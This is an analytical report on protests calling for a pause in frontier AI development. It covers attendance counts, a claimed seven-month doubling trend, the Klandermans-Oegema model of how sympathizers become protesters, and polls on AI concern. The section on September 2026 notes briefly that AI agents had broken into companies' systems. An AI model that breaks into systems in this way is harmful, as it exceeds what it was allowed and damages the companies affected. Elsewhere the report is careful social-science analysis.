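# From worry about AI to the street: how sympathizers of an AI pause become protesters, and where most drop out

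## AI pause protests and how many people attend them

An AI pause is a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. Supporters usually propose an international agreement, because a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind the rest. Most fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control such systems, though supporters also raise lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Since 2023, a few small groups have protested for a pause, mainly in London and San Francisco, where the leading AI companies have offices. Polls show wide public concern about advanced AI, but the largest march for a pause so far, in London in November 2026, drew about 1,000 people by the highest count.

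Explaining a gap of that size requires knowing exactly what the marchers ask for and how many of them there are. Their number is harder to establish than one might expect.

### The groups and what they want

PauseAI is an international federation of volunteer groups, founded in 2023. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, has organized most of the London protests. The branch wants a global pause on frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely, according to a press release from PauseAI (2026). In the federation's fuller proposal, an international agency would decide when work on stronger systems could resume. Organizers often demand less at individual marches. In February 2026, PauseAI UK mainly asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding rules, and also called on the British government to do more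 to protect citizens. PauseAI US, a separate organization, campaigns for a pause in the United States.

Stop the AI Race, whose organizer is the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, runs most of the San Francisco marches. On its event page, the group asks every lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. The promise binds only once everyone else has stopped too, so a company could make it without losing ground to competitors. The organizers also point out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to such an arrangement. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) praised the narrow demand for its elegance and would have stayed away from a march about the diffuse idea that AI is bad. The group has not always kept to this demand. For a march in September 2026,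 Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause inside the city.

Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's article *Scream if you want to move slower!* People easily mistake it for a pause campaign because it has marched alongside one. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. The group's website, titled *Let People Control AI*, lists misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and environmental damage from data centers, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight. These complaints are about AI as it already exists, and a halt to frontier development would leave most of them unresolved.

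The newest group is the coalition behind the National Walkout to Freeze AI on October 20, 2026. Its organizer, a nonprofit called Irreplaceable, launched that August. The founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). They want development to stop so that the public and Congress can set limits, which amounts to a pause. Their reasons are much more varied, though. Irreplaceable's web page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists AI researchers' warnings of human extinction alongside complaints about jobs, privacy, the climate and people's "backyards". The walkout's partners range from Stop the AI Race to National Nurses United, the Women's March and Food & Water Watch.

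### The turnout record

PauseAI UK started with two people. Miller told a local London newspaper about being the only person to join a protest that fellow campaigner Alistair Stewart organized outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). By early 2025, none of the branch's protests had reached 50 people, and a protest that summer drew a few dozen.

Attendance jumped on February 28, 2026, when PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in London's King's Cross area. PauseAI said more than 300 people attended and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

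Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race held its first big march in San Francisco, from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reported nearly 200 people, including academics and former employees of AI labs. One of the speakers recalled about 150 in an essay called *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, but added in a footnote that protests against AI or data centers on other grounds have probably been larger.

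Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the next San Francisco march, on July 11. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a photo report for the local news site Mission Local, described the crowd as "hundreds".

Turnout at a San Francisco march was tiny in September 2026, which should have been the movement's best month. AI agents had broken into companies' systems, and researchers at the leading labs were publicly warning of human extinction. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, by Foot's account, and held a protest at the gates of Downing Street. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race called a rapid-response march for the morning of Thursday, September 17, from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall. Dreamforce, the technology conference next door to Anthropic, had more than 40,000 attendees that week. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people at the protest for the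 television station KTVU, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The *New York Post* reported "a few dozen" on the march to City Hall, as quoted by Welborn (2026) in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a gloating item on a conservative commentary site. The two figures almost certainly describe one crowd at different points on its route.

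At the October walkout, KQED again found about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI in San Francisco. This was one of the rallies held across 50 cities and college campuses. If the rallies averaged two dozen people each, the walkout would have involved about 1,200 in total, more than any single march for a pause, but there is no particular reason to think San Francisco was typical.

Two larger events took place within three days in November. Malen (2026), in *Photos*, also for Mission Local, reported that more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters on the 19th, the day its shares began trading. They called for a ban on AI, on Anthropic and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design their own successors. On the 21st, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street to demand an international treaty. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres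 para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reported close to 1,000 people. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, reported "hundreds".

Two weeks later, on December 5, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led their own march in the same area. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that hundreds of people marched, demanding state controls on AI and on the growth of data centers.

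| Date | Place | Attendance | Aim | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Pause | Foot, from Miller |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Pause | Transformer |
| Sat., Feb. 28, 2026 | London | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Mixed: pause and present harms | Transformer, PauseAI |
| Sat., March 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 to nearly 200 | Conditional pause | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, Dada |
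| Sat., July 11, 2026 | San Francisco | "Hundreds" | Conditional pause | Hunter |
| Thu., Sept. 17, 2026 | San Francisco | Two dozen to a few dozen | Pause within the city | Torrez, Welborn |
| Tue., Oct. 20, 2026 | San Francisco, one of many US sites | About two dozen | Freeze, with broader grievances | KQED |
| Thu., Nov. 19, 2026 | San Francisco | More than 100 | Ban | Malen |
| Sat., Nov. 21, 2026 | London | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | Pause | Anadolu Agency, CiudadCCS, Mills |
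| Sat., Dec. 5, 2026 | London | Hundreds | Regulation, data centers | Mills |

Every 2026 event with at least one attendance count in the hundreds took place on a Saturday, except the rally on the day of Anthropic's listing. The weekday protests in September and October drew dozens of people.

### Why the counts differ

Some of the figures disagree because they count different things. For the February protest in London, for example, about 300 people were present at the busiest moment, while Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers everyone who came at any point in the day, including the discussion assembly after the march, as Transformer explained. People arrive late and leave early, so a total for the day will always exceed the peak. Miller's figures for PauseAI UK's protests generally count the peak, which is more cautious but makes them hard to compare with other people's daily totals.

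Miller considers even the peak figure of 300 highly uncertain, because the February marchers were moving and the crowd had grown too large for an organizer to see all of it from one spot. If anything, Miller thinks 300 is too low, given Pull the Plug's figure of 500.

It is harder to tell how many of the marchers came to support a pause. PauseAI UK believes that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers on the February march, which would mean about 150 people each, but many came for both. Transformer met picture-book illustrators angry about the use of their work, and often heard marchers mention data centers and water use. The crowd in San Francisco in July was similarly mixed. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the AI safety community and half from anti-data-center and similar groups. The headcount at a pause march is therefore an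 upper limit on the number of people who came to support a pause, and at a joint march the true number may be little more than half the headcount.

The three reports on the November rally in London give vague attendance figures, and none explains who did the counting or how. CiudadCCS and Mills both give about 1,000. CiudadCCS took at least its protester's quotation from international media, so its figure may be second-hand too. Mills attributes the description of the rally as PauseAI's largest to date to PauseAI itself, so the number may also have come from the organizers. Anadolu Agency's "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 999, which is compatible with a rough figure of 1,000. The agency used the same word for the February march, so its readers could not tell whether the crowd had tripled or stayed the same. The safest reading is several hundred people, with 1,000 as the top of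 the range.

### Do the protests double every seven months?

PauseAI UK claims that its protests double in size about every seven months. The branch's theory is that as AI gets more capable, more people notice the danger and join, so the crowds should grow roughly as the technology does. Miller described the branch's growth to Foot as "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI".

The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the later crowd size divided by the earlier one. Growth from 300 to 1,000 in the 8.7 months between February 28 and November 21, 2026 is 1.74 doublings, so the doubling time is about 5 months. With Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for February, the crowd doubled exactly once, in nearly 9 months. The table also includes a February crowd of 150, for PauseAI's half of the joint march, and a November crowd of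 600, an arbitrary stand-in for "hundreds".

| February crowd | Doubling time if November was 600 | Doubling time if November was 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 300 | 8.7 months | 5.0 months |
| 500 | 33 months | 8.7 months |

A doubling time of seven months falls well within that range, but this is weak support for it, because almost any figure would. A crowd of 300 that doubled every seven months would have reached about 710 by late November, which fits "hundreds" and, more loosely, 1,000.

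The November march therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim. A longer baseline suggests faster growth, if the early counts are reliable. Attendance rose from about 50 people in the summer of 2025 to 1,000 in November 2026, a doubling time of roughly 4 months. Measuring from 2023 gives 4 or 5 months, but that baseline is almost useless because it was only two people, and one more would have raised it by half.

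Critics had already questioned the trend before November. One objection was that the February 2026 march, which makes the curve look steep, was a joint event, so PauseAI was claiming growth that was partly due to others. Miller accepted that 300 might overstate the trend, but replied that sign-ups for the march, which PauseAI collected separately, had risen in a similar way. That is a fair but limited answer, because sign-ups don't measure attendance.

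The other awkward point was a protest in February 2025 that was smaller than the trend predicted. Miller called it an anomaly, saying that he had been busy and had put much less work into it, and that attendance always tracks the work that goes into organizing. This explanation is probably true, but it weakens the theory more than the small crowd did. If turnout depends on how many hours the organizers put in, rising attendance may reflect a branch gaining staff and volunteers more than the progress of AI.

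Pressed on these points, Miller conceded that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. He stood by a weaker claim, that the protests are growing and that the growth is speeding up. The London protests have grown, but whether their growth is speeding up depends entirely on how many of the 300 people at the joint march in February 2026 are counted as PauseAI's. If all 300 are counted, the doubling time lengthens from about 3 months before the march to 5 months after it, so growth slowed. If only 150 are counted, it shortens from 5 months to about 3, so growth sped up. It is unclear from the record which of these happened.

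Growth also may not have followed a smooth curve. Miller told Foot that it had been fairly steady for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed", when the September news broke. A single surge between two marches can produce the same attendance at both as nine months of steady doubling, but it gives little basis for predicting the next nine months.

San Francisco provides a partial check on the curve, and attendance there did not follow it. If the 150 to 200 people of March 2026 had doubled every seven months, between 330 and 440 would have attended on November 19. The rally that day drew more than 100, and the two before it drew dozens. The comparison is rough, since the later rallies were held on weekdays and had different demands, and PauseAI UK never claimed that its curve applied to California. It still has some value because the same advances in AI and the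 same alarming headlines reached both cities.

PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. One critic extended the seven-month doubling trend to February 2029 and arrived at about 10,000 marchers. Even from the more generous starting figure of 1,000 in November 2026, the trend would not reach a million until the second half of 2032. In the branch's scenario, a serious but survivable AI catastrophe brings the crowd out all at once, so it doesn't rely on doubling.

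## The four steps from sympathy to participation

Almost every protest draws only a small share of the people who support its cause. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, notes that even mass mobilizations rarely involve more than a few percent of a population. Surveys in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 found that only 6% to 7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration, on any issue, in the previous year. Some of the gap between polls about AI and turnout at marches against it would therefore exist for almost any cause.

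Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, who studied the Dutch peace movement of the 1980s, developed the standard way to analyze the gap between sympathy and participation. They treated participation as the end of a series of steps, so anyone who stayed away must have dropped out at one of them.

### The model

*Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (Klandermans and Oegema, 1987) distinguishes four steps. A person must become part of the movement's mobilization potential, be targeted by a mobilization attempt, become motivated to take part, and overcome any barriers.

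To be part of a movement's mobilization potential, a person must accept its methods as well as agree with its cause. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* gives the example of Earth First!, an environmental group whose members have driven nails into trees to deter logging companies from cutting them down. Many people who oppose commercial logging on federal land do not accept this tactic, so they are outside Earth First!'s mobilization potential. They might well be part of the mobilization potential of a group that only wrote to Congress.

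A mobilization attempt then has to reach the sympathizer with details of what is happening, where and when. The next step is motivation to attend that particular event. Someone can badly want a policy changed and still see no point in spending a Saturday at a protest, so they also have to think going is worthwhile. The last step is overcoming barriers, such as illness or a shift at work, that could stop someone who wants to go.

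The four steps give four possible reasons why someone didn't take part: they had no sympathy for the movement, heard no appeal, didn't want to go, or couldn't. An organizer can do something about each, but the remedies have little in common. Klandermans and Oegema defend the model partly for this practical reason and partly because each step takes a different theory to explain.

Klandermans had made a broader distinction in 1984 between consensus mobilization, which wins people over to a movement's view, and action mobilization, which gets people who already agree to take part. The first of the four steps belongs to consensus mobilization and the other three to action mobilization. *Open and Closed Mobilization Patterns* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) matches each of those three with a task for the organizer.

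| Step for the individual | Task for the organizer | Type of mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the mobilization potential | Persuade people of the movement's goals and methods | Consensus |
| Becoming the target of a mobilization attempt | Build recruitment networks and spread the word through them | Action |
| Becoming motivated | Make the benefits of going outweigh the costs | Action |
| Overcoming barriers | Help people who want to go get there | Action |

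Organizers don't fully control the first step. *Dynamics of Mobilization* (2023), a chapter in a book on the psychology of protest, adds a process called consensus formation, in which news and everyday conversation shift opinion without anyone campaigning for it. A movement can therefore gain sympathizers it did nothing to persuade, and it may not know who they are. Finding and reaching people who want to protest is easy when they all work for one company or live in one neighborhood, as Klandermans (2022) observes in *Consensus and Action Mobilization*, but often they don't.

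The order of the steps implies that people outside the mobilization potential are unlikely to turn up even if organizers actively pursue them, according to *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2025). If so, inviting someone who doesn't yet agree is mostly a waste of effort.

### The Dutch demonstration of 1983

The model's first test was a protest against a plan to deploy American nuclear cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The KKN, a Dutch campaign against the missiles, called a mass demonstration in The Hague for October 29, 1983. *Voordat de bom(b) valt* (Tielen, 2021), a history thesis on the British and Dutch peace movements, reproduces the poster showing that date.

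*Micromobilization* reports that in Klandermans and Oegema's population sample, 74% opposed the missiles and 4% took part in the demonstration. That is a very high turnout for a protest, more than half the share of Europeans who, in the later surveys, had attended any demonstration in a whole year. Yet almost 19 out of 20 opponents of the missiles stayed away.

The opponents who did go had been in contact with the peace movement, knew other people who intended to go, and weren't prevented by things such as work or illness. They also believed that going would push the Dutch government to do more against the nuclear arms race, though they didn't expect it to stop the missiles. A protest can evidently draw a huge crowd without much hope of achieving its main demand, provided that people expect it to do some lesser good.

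Appeals from friends, relatives and neighbors also influenced who intended to go more than contact from a peace organization did. This doesn't quite fit the model, which treats hearing about a protest and wanting to attend it as separate steps. A neighbor who mentions the march and offers a ride informs and motivates someone at once, and perhaps removes a barrier to attending as well.

### Turnout as a product

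The model translates directly into arithmetic. Turnout is the size of the population multiplied by four stage rates:

turnout = N × s × a × m × b

Here N is the population and s is the share of it in the mobilization potential. The rate a is the share of those sympathizers whom a mobilization attempt reaches, m is the share of the people reached who become motivated, and b is the share of the motivated who overcome any barriers and attend.

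In the Dutch case, s is 0.74 if everyone who opposed the missiles counts as a sympathizer, and turnout divided by N is 0.04. The three remaining rates must multiply to 0.04 ÷ 0.74, or 0.054. Out of every 1,000 people, 40 protested, 260 did not oppose the missiles, and nearly three times as many, 700, opposed them but stayed away.

At least one of the three steps after sympathy lost 62% or more of the people who reached it, however the losses were divided. The shares of people who continued at each step multiply to 0.054, so if they were equal, each would be about 0.38. If one share was higher than that, another must have been lower.

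Counting all 74% as sympathizers is generous, because sympathizers in the model must also accept the means, and some opponents of the missiles surely disliked street protest. If one in five did, the mobilization potential would fall to 59% of the population, and the share of it that attended would rise from 5.4% to 6.8%. Some of the loss would shift to the first step, but most would still occur in the later steps.

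A case from the United States allows a rough estimate of all four rates. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, local residents set up an organization to prevent the restart of the plant and monitor the cleanup. Walsh and Warland (1983), whose results appear in *Micromobilization*, found that only 13% of the residents who shared these goals took part in its activities. The other 87% gave their reasons, and most of these fit one of the four steps:

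- **Outside the mobilization potential, 10%:** they disagreed with the group's tactics or denied that the problem was serious.
- **Not reached, 34%:** they didn't know that the organization existed, or nobody had invited them.
- **Not motivated, 23%:** they were against joining groups, felt powerless, thought others could do the job, found the issue too technical, or cited social pressures.
- **Held back by barriers, 25%:** they had family and personal preoccupations, or economic pressures.

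The last 8% gave other reasons. Spreading those people across the four categories in proportion gives the following funnel.

| Step | Left out of every 100 residents who shared the goals | Stage rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the mobilization potential | 91 | 91% |
| Reached | 58 | 64% |
| Motivated | 37 | 63% |
| Took part | 13 | 35% |

Self-reported reasons are least trustworthy at the last step, where the low rate suggests that practical obstacles did the most to reduce participation. "Family and personal preoccupations", which 18% of the absentees gave, is the most respectable excuse on the list, and a resident who simply didn't care enough might well have used it. If half of those people really lacked motivation, the last two rates become 48% and 46%, and no single step stands out. The case also concerns work for a local organization, which asks more of people than one afternoon's march.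 It does show fairly clearly how much a movement can lose by being unknown. About a third of the absentees, all of them living near the plant, had either never heard of the organization or never been invited.

### What perfecting one step can achieve

Because turnout is the product of the four steps' rates, raising any one rate multiplies the final crowd by the same factor. If organizers raise one rate from p to 1 and the other three stay the same, turnout grows by a factor of 1/p, which is the most that step can contribute.

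This ceiling is low for any step at which a movement already does well. The Dutch peace movement's consensus mobilization had largely succeeded by October 1983, so further persuasion could have added little to turnout. If the movement had persuaded everyone in the country to oppose the missiles, turnout would have risen by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35, from 4% of the population to 5.4%. Perfecting all three later steps would have multiplied it by 18.5.

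For the same reason, a small improvement raises turnout most at the weakest step. Raising a step's rate from 74% to 84% increases turnout by 14%, whereas raising it from 20% to 30% increases turnout by half. This assumes that a ten-point gain takes the same effort at either step, which may not be true.

Even the ceiling is usually too high, because it assumes that people newly brought through a step are like those who got through unaided, which is probably false. Klandermans argues that people with ties to a movement's networks are more likely both to hear from it and to take part once they do. Organizers add to the difference by starting with the people they know. *Mobilizing Usual versus Unusual Protesters* (Walgrave, Wouters and Ketelaars, 2022) cites earlier studies suggesting that recruiters find it easier to target people with the typical traits of protesters, such as education and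 an interest in politics. The people nobody has asked are therefore less likely, on average, to take part if someone does ask them.

A small correction to the formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance that a newly added person gets through the remaining steps, divided by the same chance for someone who passed without help. Perfecting the step then multiplies turnout by

1 + r × (1 − p) / p

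When r is 1, this reduces to 1/p. Suppose that appeals reach a quarter of sympathizers. Reaching the rest would quadruple turnout if they were as likely to attend as those already reached, but would multiply it by only 1.75 if they were a quarter as likely.

The correction is probably largest for consensus mobilization, because a person whom a campaign has only just persuaded to agree mildly still has three steps to go and little enthusiasm. It disappears at the last step, where 1/p is exact, because a motivated person who gets past a barrier is at the protest and has no later step at which to drop out.

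The figure 1/p could be too low, because its derivation holds the other three rates fixed and they may change. People are less willing to join a protest that they expect to be small, because a small protest is unlikely to achieve anything. Klandermans compares this expectation to a self-fulfilling prophecy. An invitation drive big enough to convince sympathizers that many people will come could therefore also raise motivation, including among those who had already heard about the protest. How often this outweighs the newcomers' weaker commitment has to be measured, and probably depends on whether the drive is large enough for people to notice.

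### Do people really take the steps in order?

Few studies can test the sequence, because most protest surveys cover only people who showed up. A proper test needs data on potential participants before the event and on what they then did. In *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, Van Laer (2017) ran such a test for a national climate demonstration in Belgium, using data on 2,100 potential and actual participants.

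Different things mattered at different stages, as the model predicts. According to the summary by Mercea and colleagues, people entered the mobilization potential because they were angry about the issue and believed in their own power to affect it. Whether they were then willing to attend depended on their ties to organizations, friends and family, and on their belief in what people can achieve together. Motives and ties both made them more likely to actually go.

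These results support separate stages, but not a separate cause for each one. In the 1987 model, networks mainly pass on the appeal to take part. In Belgium, they were also associated with wanting to attend, and they still mattered at the last step. A sympathizer with a friend in the movement therefore has an advantage at every step, which is another reason to distrust calculations that change the rate at one step and hold the others fixed.

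Barriers may also matter earlier than their place in the sequence implies. Mercea and colleagues describe two studies, by Beyerlein and Hipp (2006) and Xiao and McCright (2012), in which commitments such as a job, a marriage or children made people less willing to protest. Among people who were willing, such commitments made a difference only for women. Busy people seem to rule themselves out before they form an intention to protest, so a count of motivated people who couldn't come will miss much of the effect of being busy.

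The survey by Mercea and colleagues is much broader than the Belgian study but less detailed. In February and March 2022, the polling company YouGov asked 10,347 people in six European countries whether they had taken part in a public demonstration in the past three years. The researchers classed people who had as protesters, people who hadn't but might as potential protesters, and everyone else, including those who didn't know, as non-protesters. The last column below shows protesters as a share of everyone open to protest (protesters plus potential protesters).

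| Country | Non-protesters | Potential protesters | Protesters | Protesters as a share of those open to protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51% | 37% | 12% | 24% |
| Denmark | 50% | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| Hungary | 43% | 38% | 19% | 33% |
| Romania | 37% | 40% | 22% | 35% |
| Germany | 47% | 31% | 22% | 42% |
| Italy | 35% | 36% | 29% | 45% |
| All six | 44% | 36% | 20% | 36% |

The conversion rate of 36% is hardly comparable to the 5.4% of Dutch missile opponents who attended, because the survey counts any demonstration on any subject over three years, while the Dutch figure covers a single demonstration. The survey also relies on people's memory and honesty, and part of the period fell under pandemic restrictions. Differences between countries are more informative, since everyone answered the same question. Britain, where the largest marches for an AI pause have taken place,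 has the lowest conversion rate of the six countries.

People who were dissatisfied with their government, thought the national economy was getting worse, or had a strong interest in politics were more likely to be potential or actual protesters than non-protesters. But none of these traits distinguished people who had protested from those who only might. Grievances and political interest seem to make people open to protest, but don't seem to make those who are already open to it more likely to take part.

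Having activist friends or relatives was most strongly associated with having protested. Belonging to an organization helped too, but only for people with few activist contacts. People who wrote about protests online and those who knew more about politics were also more likely to have moved from potential to actual protest. Caring for dependents and living with a partner made no difference, which is evidence against the more obvious kinds of barrier. Short-term barriers, such as a child being sick on the day of a march, could still matter, because a survey about the past three years can't detect them.

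The paper's regression results show that people who believed protest could influence their country's situation were more likely to have protested than to be merely open to it. Its conclusion contradicts this by listing the same belief among the factors that don't separate those two groups. The regression results are the better guide, and they agree with the Dutch finding that people who went to The Hague expected to achieve something.

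However, a survey taken at a single moment can't establish what came first. Having activist friends may lead people to protest, but people also make such friends by protesting. Political knowledge could likewise result from taking part.

*The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), a study of the American anti-abortion movement by the sociologist Ziad Munson, shows how serious this problem of order can be. Many of the activists formed their convictions only after joining, which should hardly ever happen under the 1987 model.

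*Micromobilization* reports a pattern similar to the one among Munson's activists. Of the 34 women activists interviewed, only 8 had become involved on their own initiative. Friends or acquaintances had recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends 3, and other relatives 10. Many of the women said that a change in their beliefs had led them into the movement, but most of them had met its members before their beliefs changed. People evidently describe how they became activists in the model's order even when events happened in a different order, so surveys that ask participants why they joined will tend to overstate how well the model fits.

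Some evidence from the movement Munson studied supports the opposite view. *Micromobilization* also reports Luker's comparison of activists on both sides of the abortion debate, which found that pro-life activists were more likely than pro-choice ones to have sought out their movement by themselves. People who go looking for a movement presumably agree with it already. Both routes must exist, and their relative importance probably varies with the period and the local group.

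Munson and the Dutch study also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of participation. Activists spend months or years among people who share a cause, which gives their beliefs time to change, while a demonstration lasts an afternoon. Someone who comes to please a friend may well go home believing in the cause, but such people can't make up most of a crowd of hundreds of thousands.

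### What survives of the model

The chance that a person sympathizes, hears the appeal, wants to go and can go equals the chance that they sympathize, times the chance that they hear the appeal given that they sympathize, and so on. This rule of probability holds even if some people passed the steps backwards or all at once. A different order would give different stage rates but the same product. The calculation requires only that everyone in the crowd has met all four conditions by the day of the protest.

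Whether someone counts as a sympathizer depends on when researchers measure sympathy. A poll taken months before a march will miss some people whose friends later persuade them, and Klandermans accepts that people also lose their sympathy during a campaign. The mobilization potential is therefore better understood as the number of sympathizers on a given date than as a fixed pool.

The formula would need a separate term for people who attend without agreeing at all, and this term matters more the less popular the cause is. In the Dutch case, if one in 200 of the people who didn't oppose the missiles had come anyway, they would have made up only about 3% of the crowd. For an unpopular cause, the proportion can be much larger. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of 100,000 sympathize with a movement, and 100 of them attend its march. If just one in 2,000 of the other residents accompanies a friend,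 that adds 45 people, and nearly a third of the marchers are from outside the mobilization potential. A small movement that invites only people who already agree may be missing a good part of its possible crowd and some of its future activists.

The division between consensus and action mobilization is the claim that has held up best. It fits the 700 in every 1,000 Dutch people who opposed the missiles but stayed away. It also fits the six-country survey, where grievances distinguished people open to protest from everyone else, but not those who had gone from those who hadn't. McAdam (1986), as Mercea and colleagues recount, had reached a similar view from American research, finding that differences in attitude could hardly explain why so few potential participants took part, and that a social tie to a recruiter explained much more.

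The model's weakest part is that it assigns one cause to each step: people are invited through their networks, decide by weighing the pros and cons, and are hindered by circumstances only at the end. Personal ties matter at nearly every stage in nearly every study. Estimating the rate for each of the four steps is still worthwhile because it shows where people drop out, but a low rate at one step doesn't prove that the remedy lies there. Sympathizers who have heard about a march and don't want to go may need a better argument for going, or just someone to go with.

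## Who counts as a sympathizer of an AI pause

Klandermans and Oegema define a sympathizer as someone who favors both a movement's goal and its means. A sympathizer of an AI pause therefore wants development of the most advanced AI to stop and approves of street protest as a way to stop it. Pollsters ask about AI constantly, but the most quoted polls measure something looser than this.

People who cite these polls often merge four groups, each roughly a subset of the one before: people uneasy about AI; people who want regulation; people who want an AI pause or a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans); and the mobilization potential, which is only the people who want a pause and approve of protesting for it.

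### From unease to a pause

Unease about AI is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. In Britain, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) found that seven in ten people are worried about AI's economic impact.

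These figures are weak evidence of what people want done. Elena Simperl, who directs an AI institute at King's, concluded from the British results that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (quoted by Greenberg in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). Someone who expects to lose a job to software that already exists would gain little from a halt to frontier models. Americans' fears don't match the pause movement's main argument very closely either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so autonomously.

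Poll results on the general mood about AI also vary by pollster and date. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that slightly more Americans were excited about AI (36%) than concerned (33%).

Support for regulation is broader still. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support falls when the question includes an alternative. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found that laws and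 regulation would make 72% of people more comfortable with AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. This is a weak form of support, because people can find a law reassuring without demanding one.

When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

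The same sample answered all of Quinnipiac's questions, so subtraction gives the minimum share of people who hold one view without the other. At least 43% of American adults are concerned about human survival but did not choose the option to stop, and at least 56% support mandatory standards but did not choose it. At least about two-thirds of those who support mandatory standards are therefore outside the mobilization potential for a pause, even before considering whether they would protest.

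Some polls show much higher support for a pause. Just under two-thirds of American adults support an immediate pause until safety is proven, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). In Britain, a 2023 poll by YouGov and the campaign group ControlAI, reported by the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), found 60% in favor of a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The sponsors of both polls campaign for limits on advanced AI.

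| Group | Question | Source, sample and date | Sponsor campaigns on AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneasy, US | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults, Sept. 2026 | No | 73% very or somewhat |
| Uneasy, US | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Labow, 2,140 adults, Sept. 24–28, 2026 | No | 64% too quickly |
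| Uneasy, UK | Are you worried about AI's economic impact? | King's College London, UK public, May 2026 | No | 7 in 10 |
| Regulation, US | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Quinnipiac University Poll, as above | No | 86% |
| Regulation, US | Strict regulation or minimal regulation? | Rutgers University, adults, Aug. 2026 | No | 59% strict |
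| Regulation, US | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | Yes | 86% |
| Regulation, UK | Would laws make you more comfortable with AI? | Ada Lovelace Institute, in Transformer, British public, 2025 | Researches AI policy | 72% |
| Pause, US | Which of four options should AI companies choose? | Quinnipiac University Poll, as above | No | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
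| Pause, US | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Future of Life Institute, adults, Oct. 2025 | Yes | Just under two-thirds |
| Ban, UK | Do you support a global ban on AI smarter than humans? | ControlAI and YouGov, in Campaign for AI Safety, Oct. 2023 | Yes | 60% |

The table paraphrases most of the questions. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it released an earlier poll, *New Polling*, in 2026 with a statement from an allied group that "we need AI legislation now". The sponsor chose which questions to ask and had an interest in high numbers, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

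### Why one poll finds twice as much support as another

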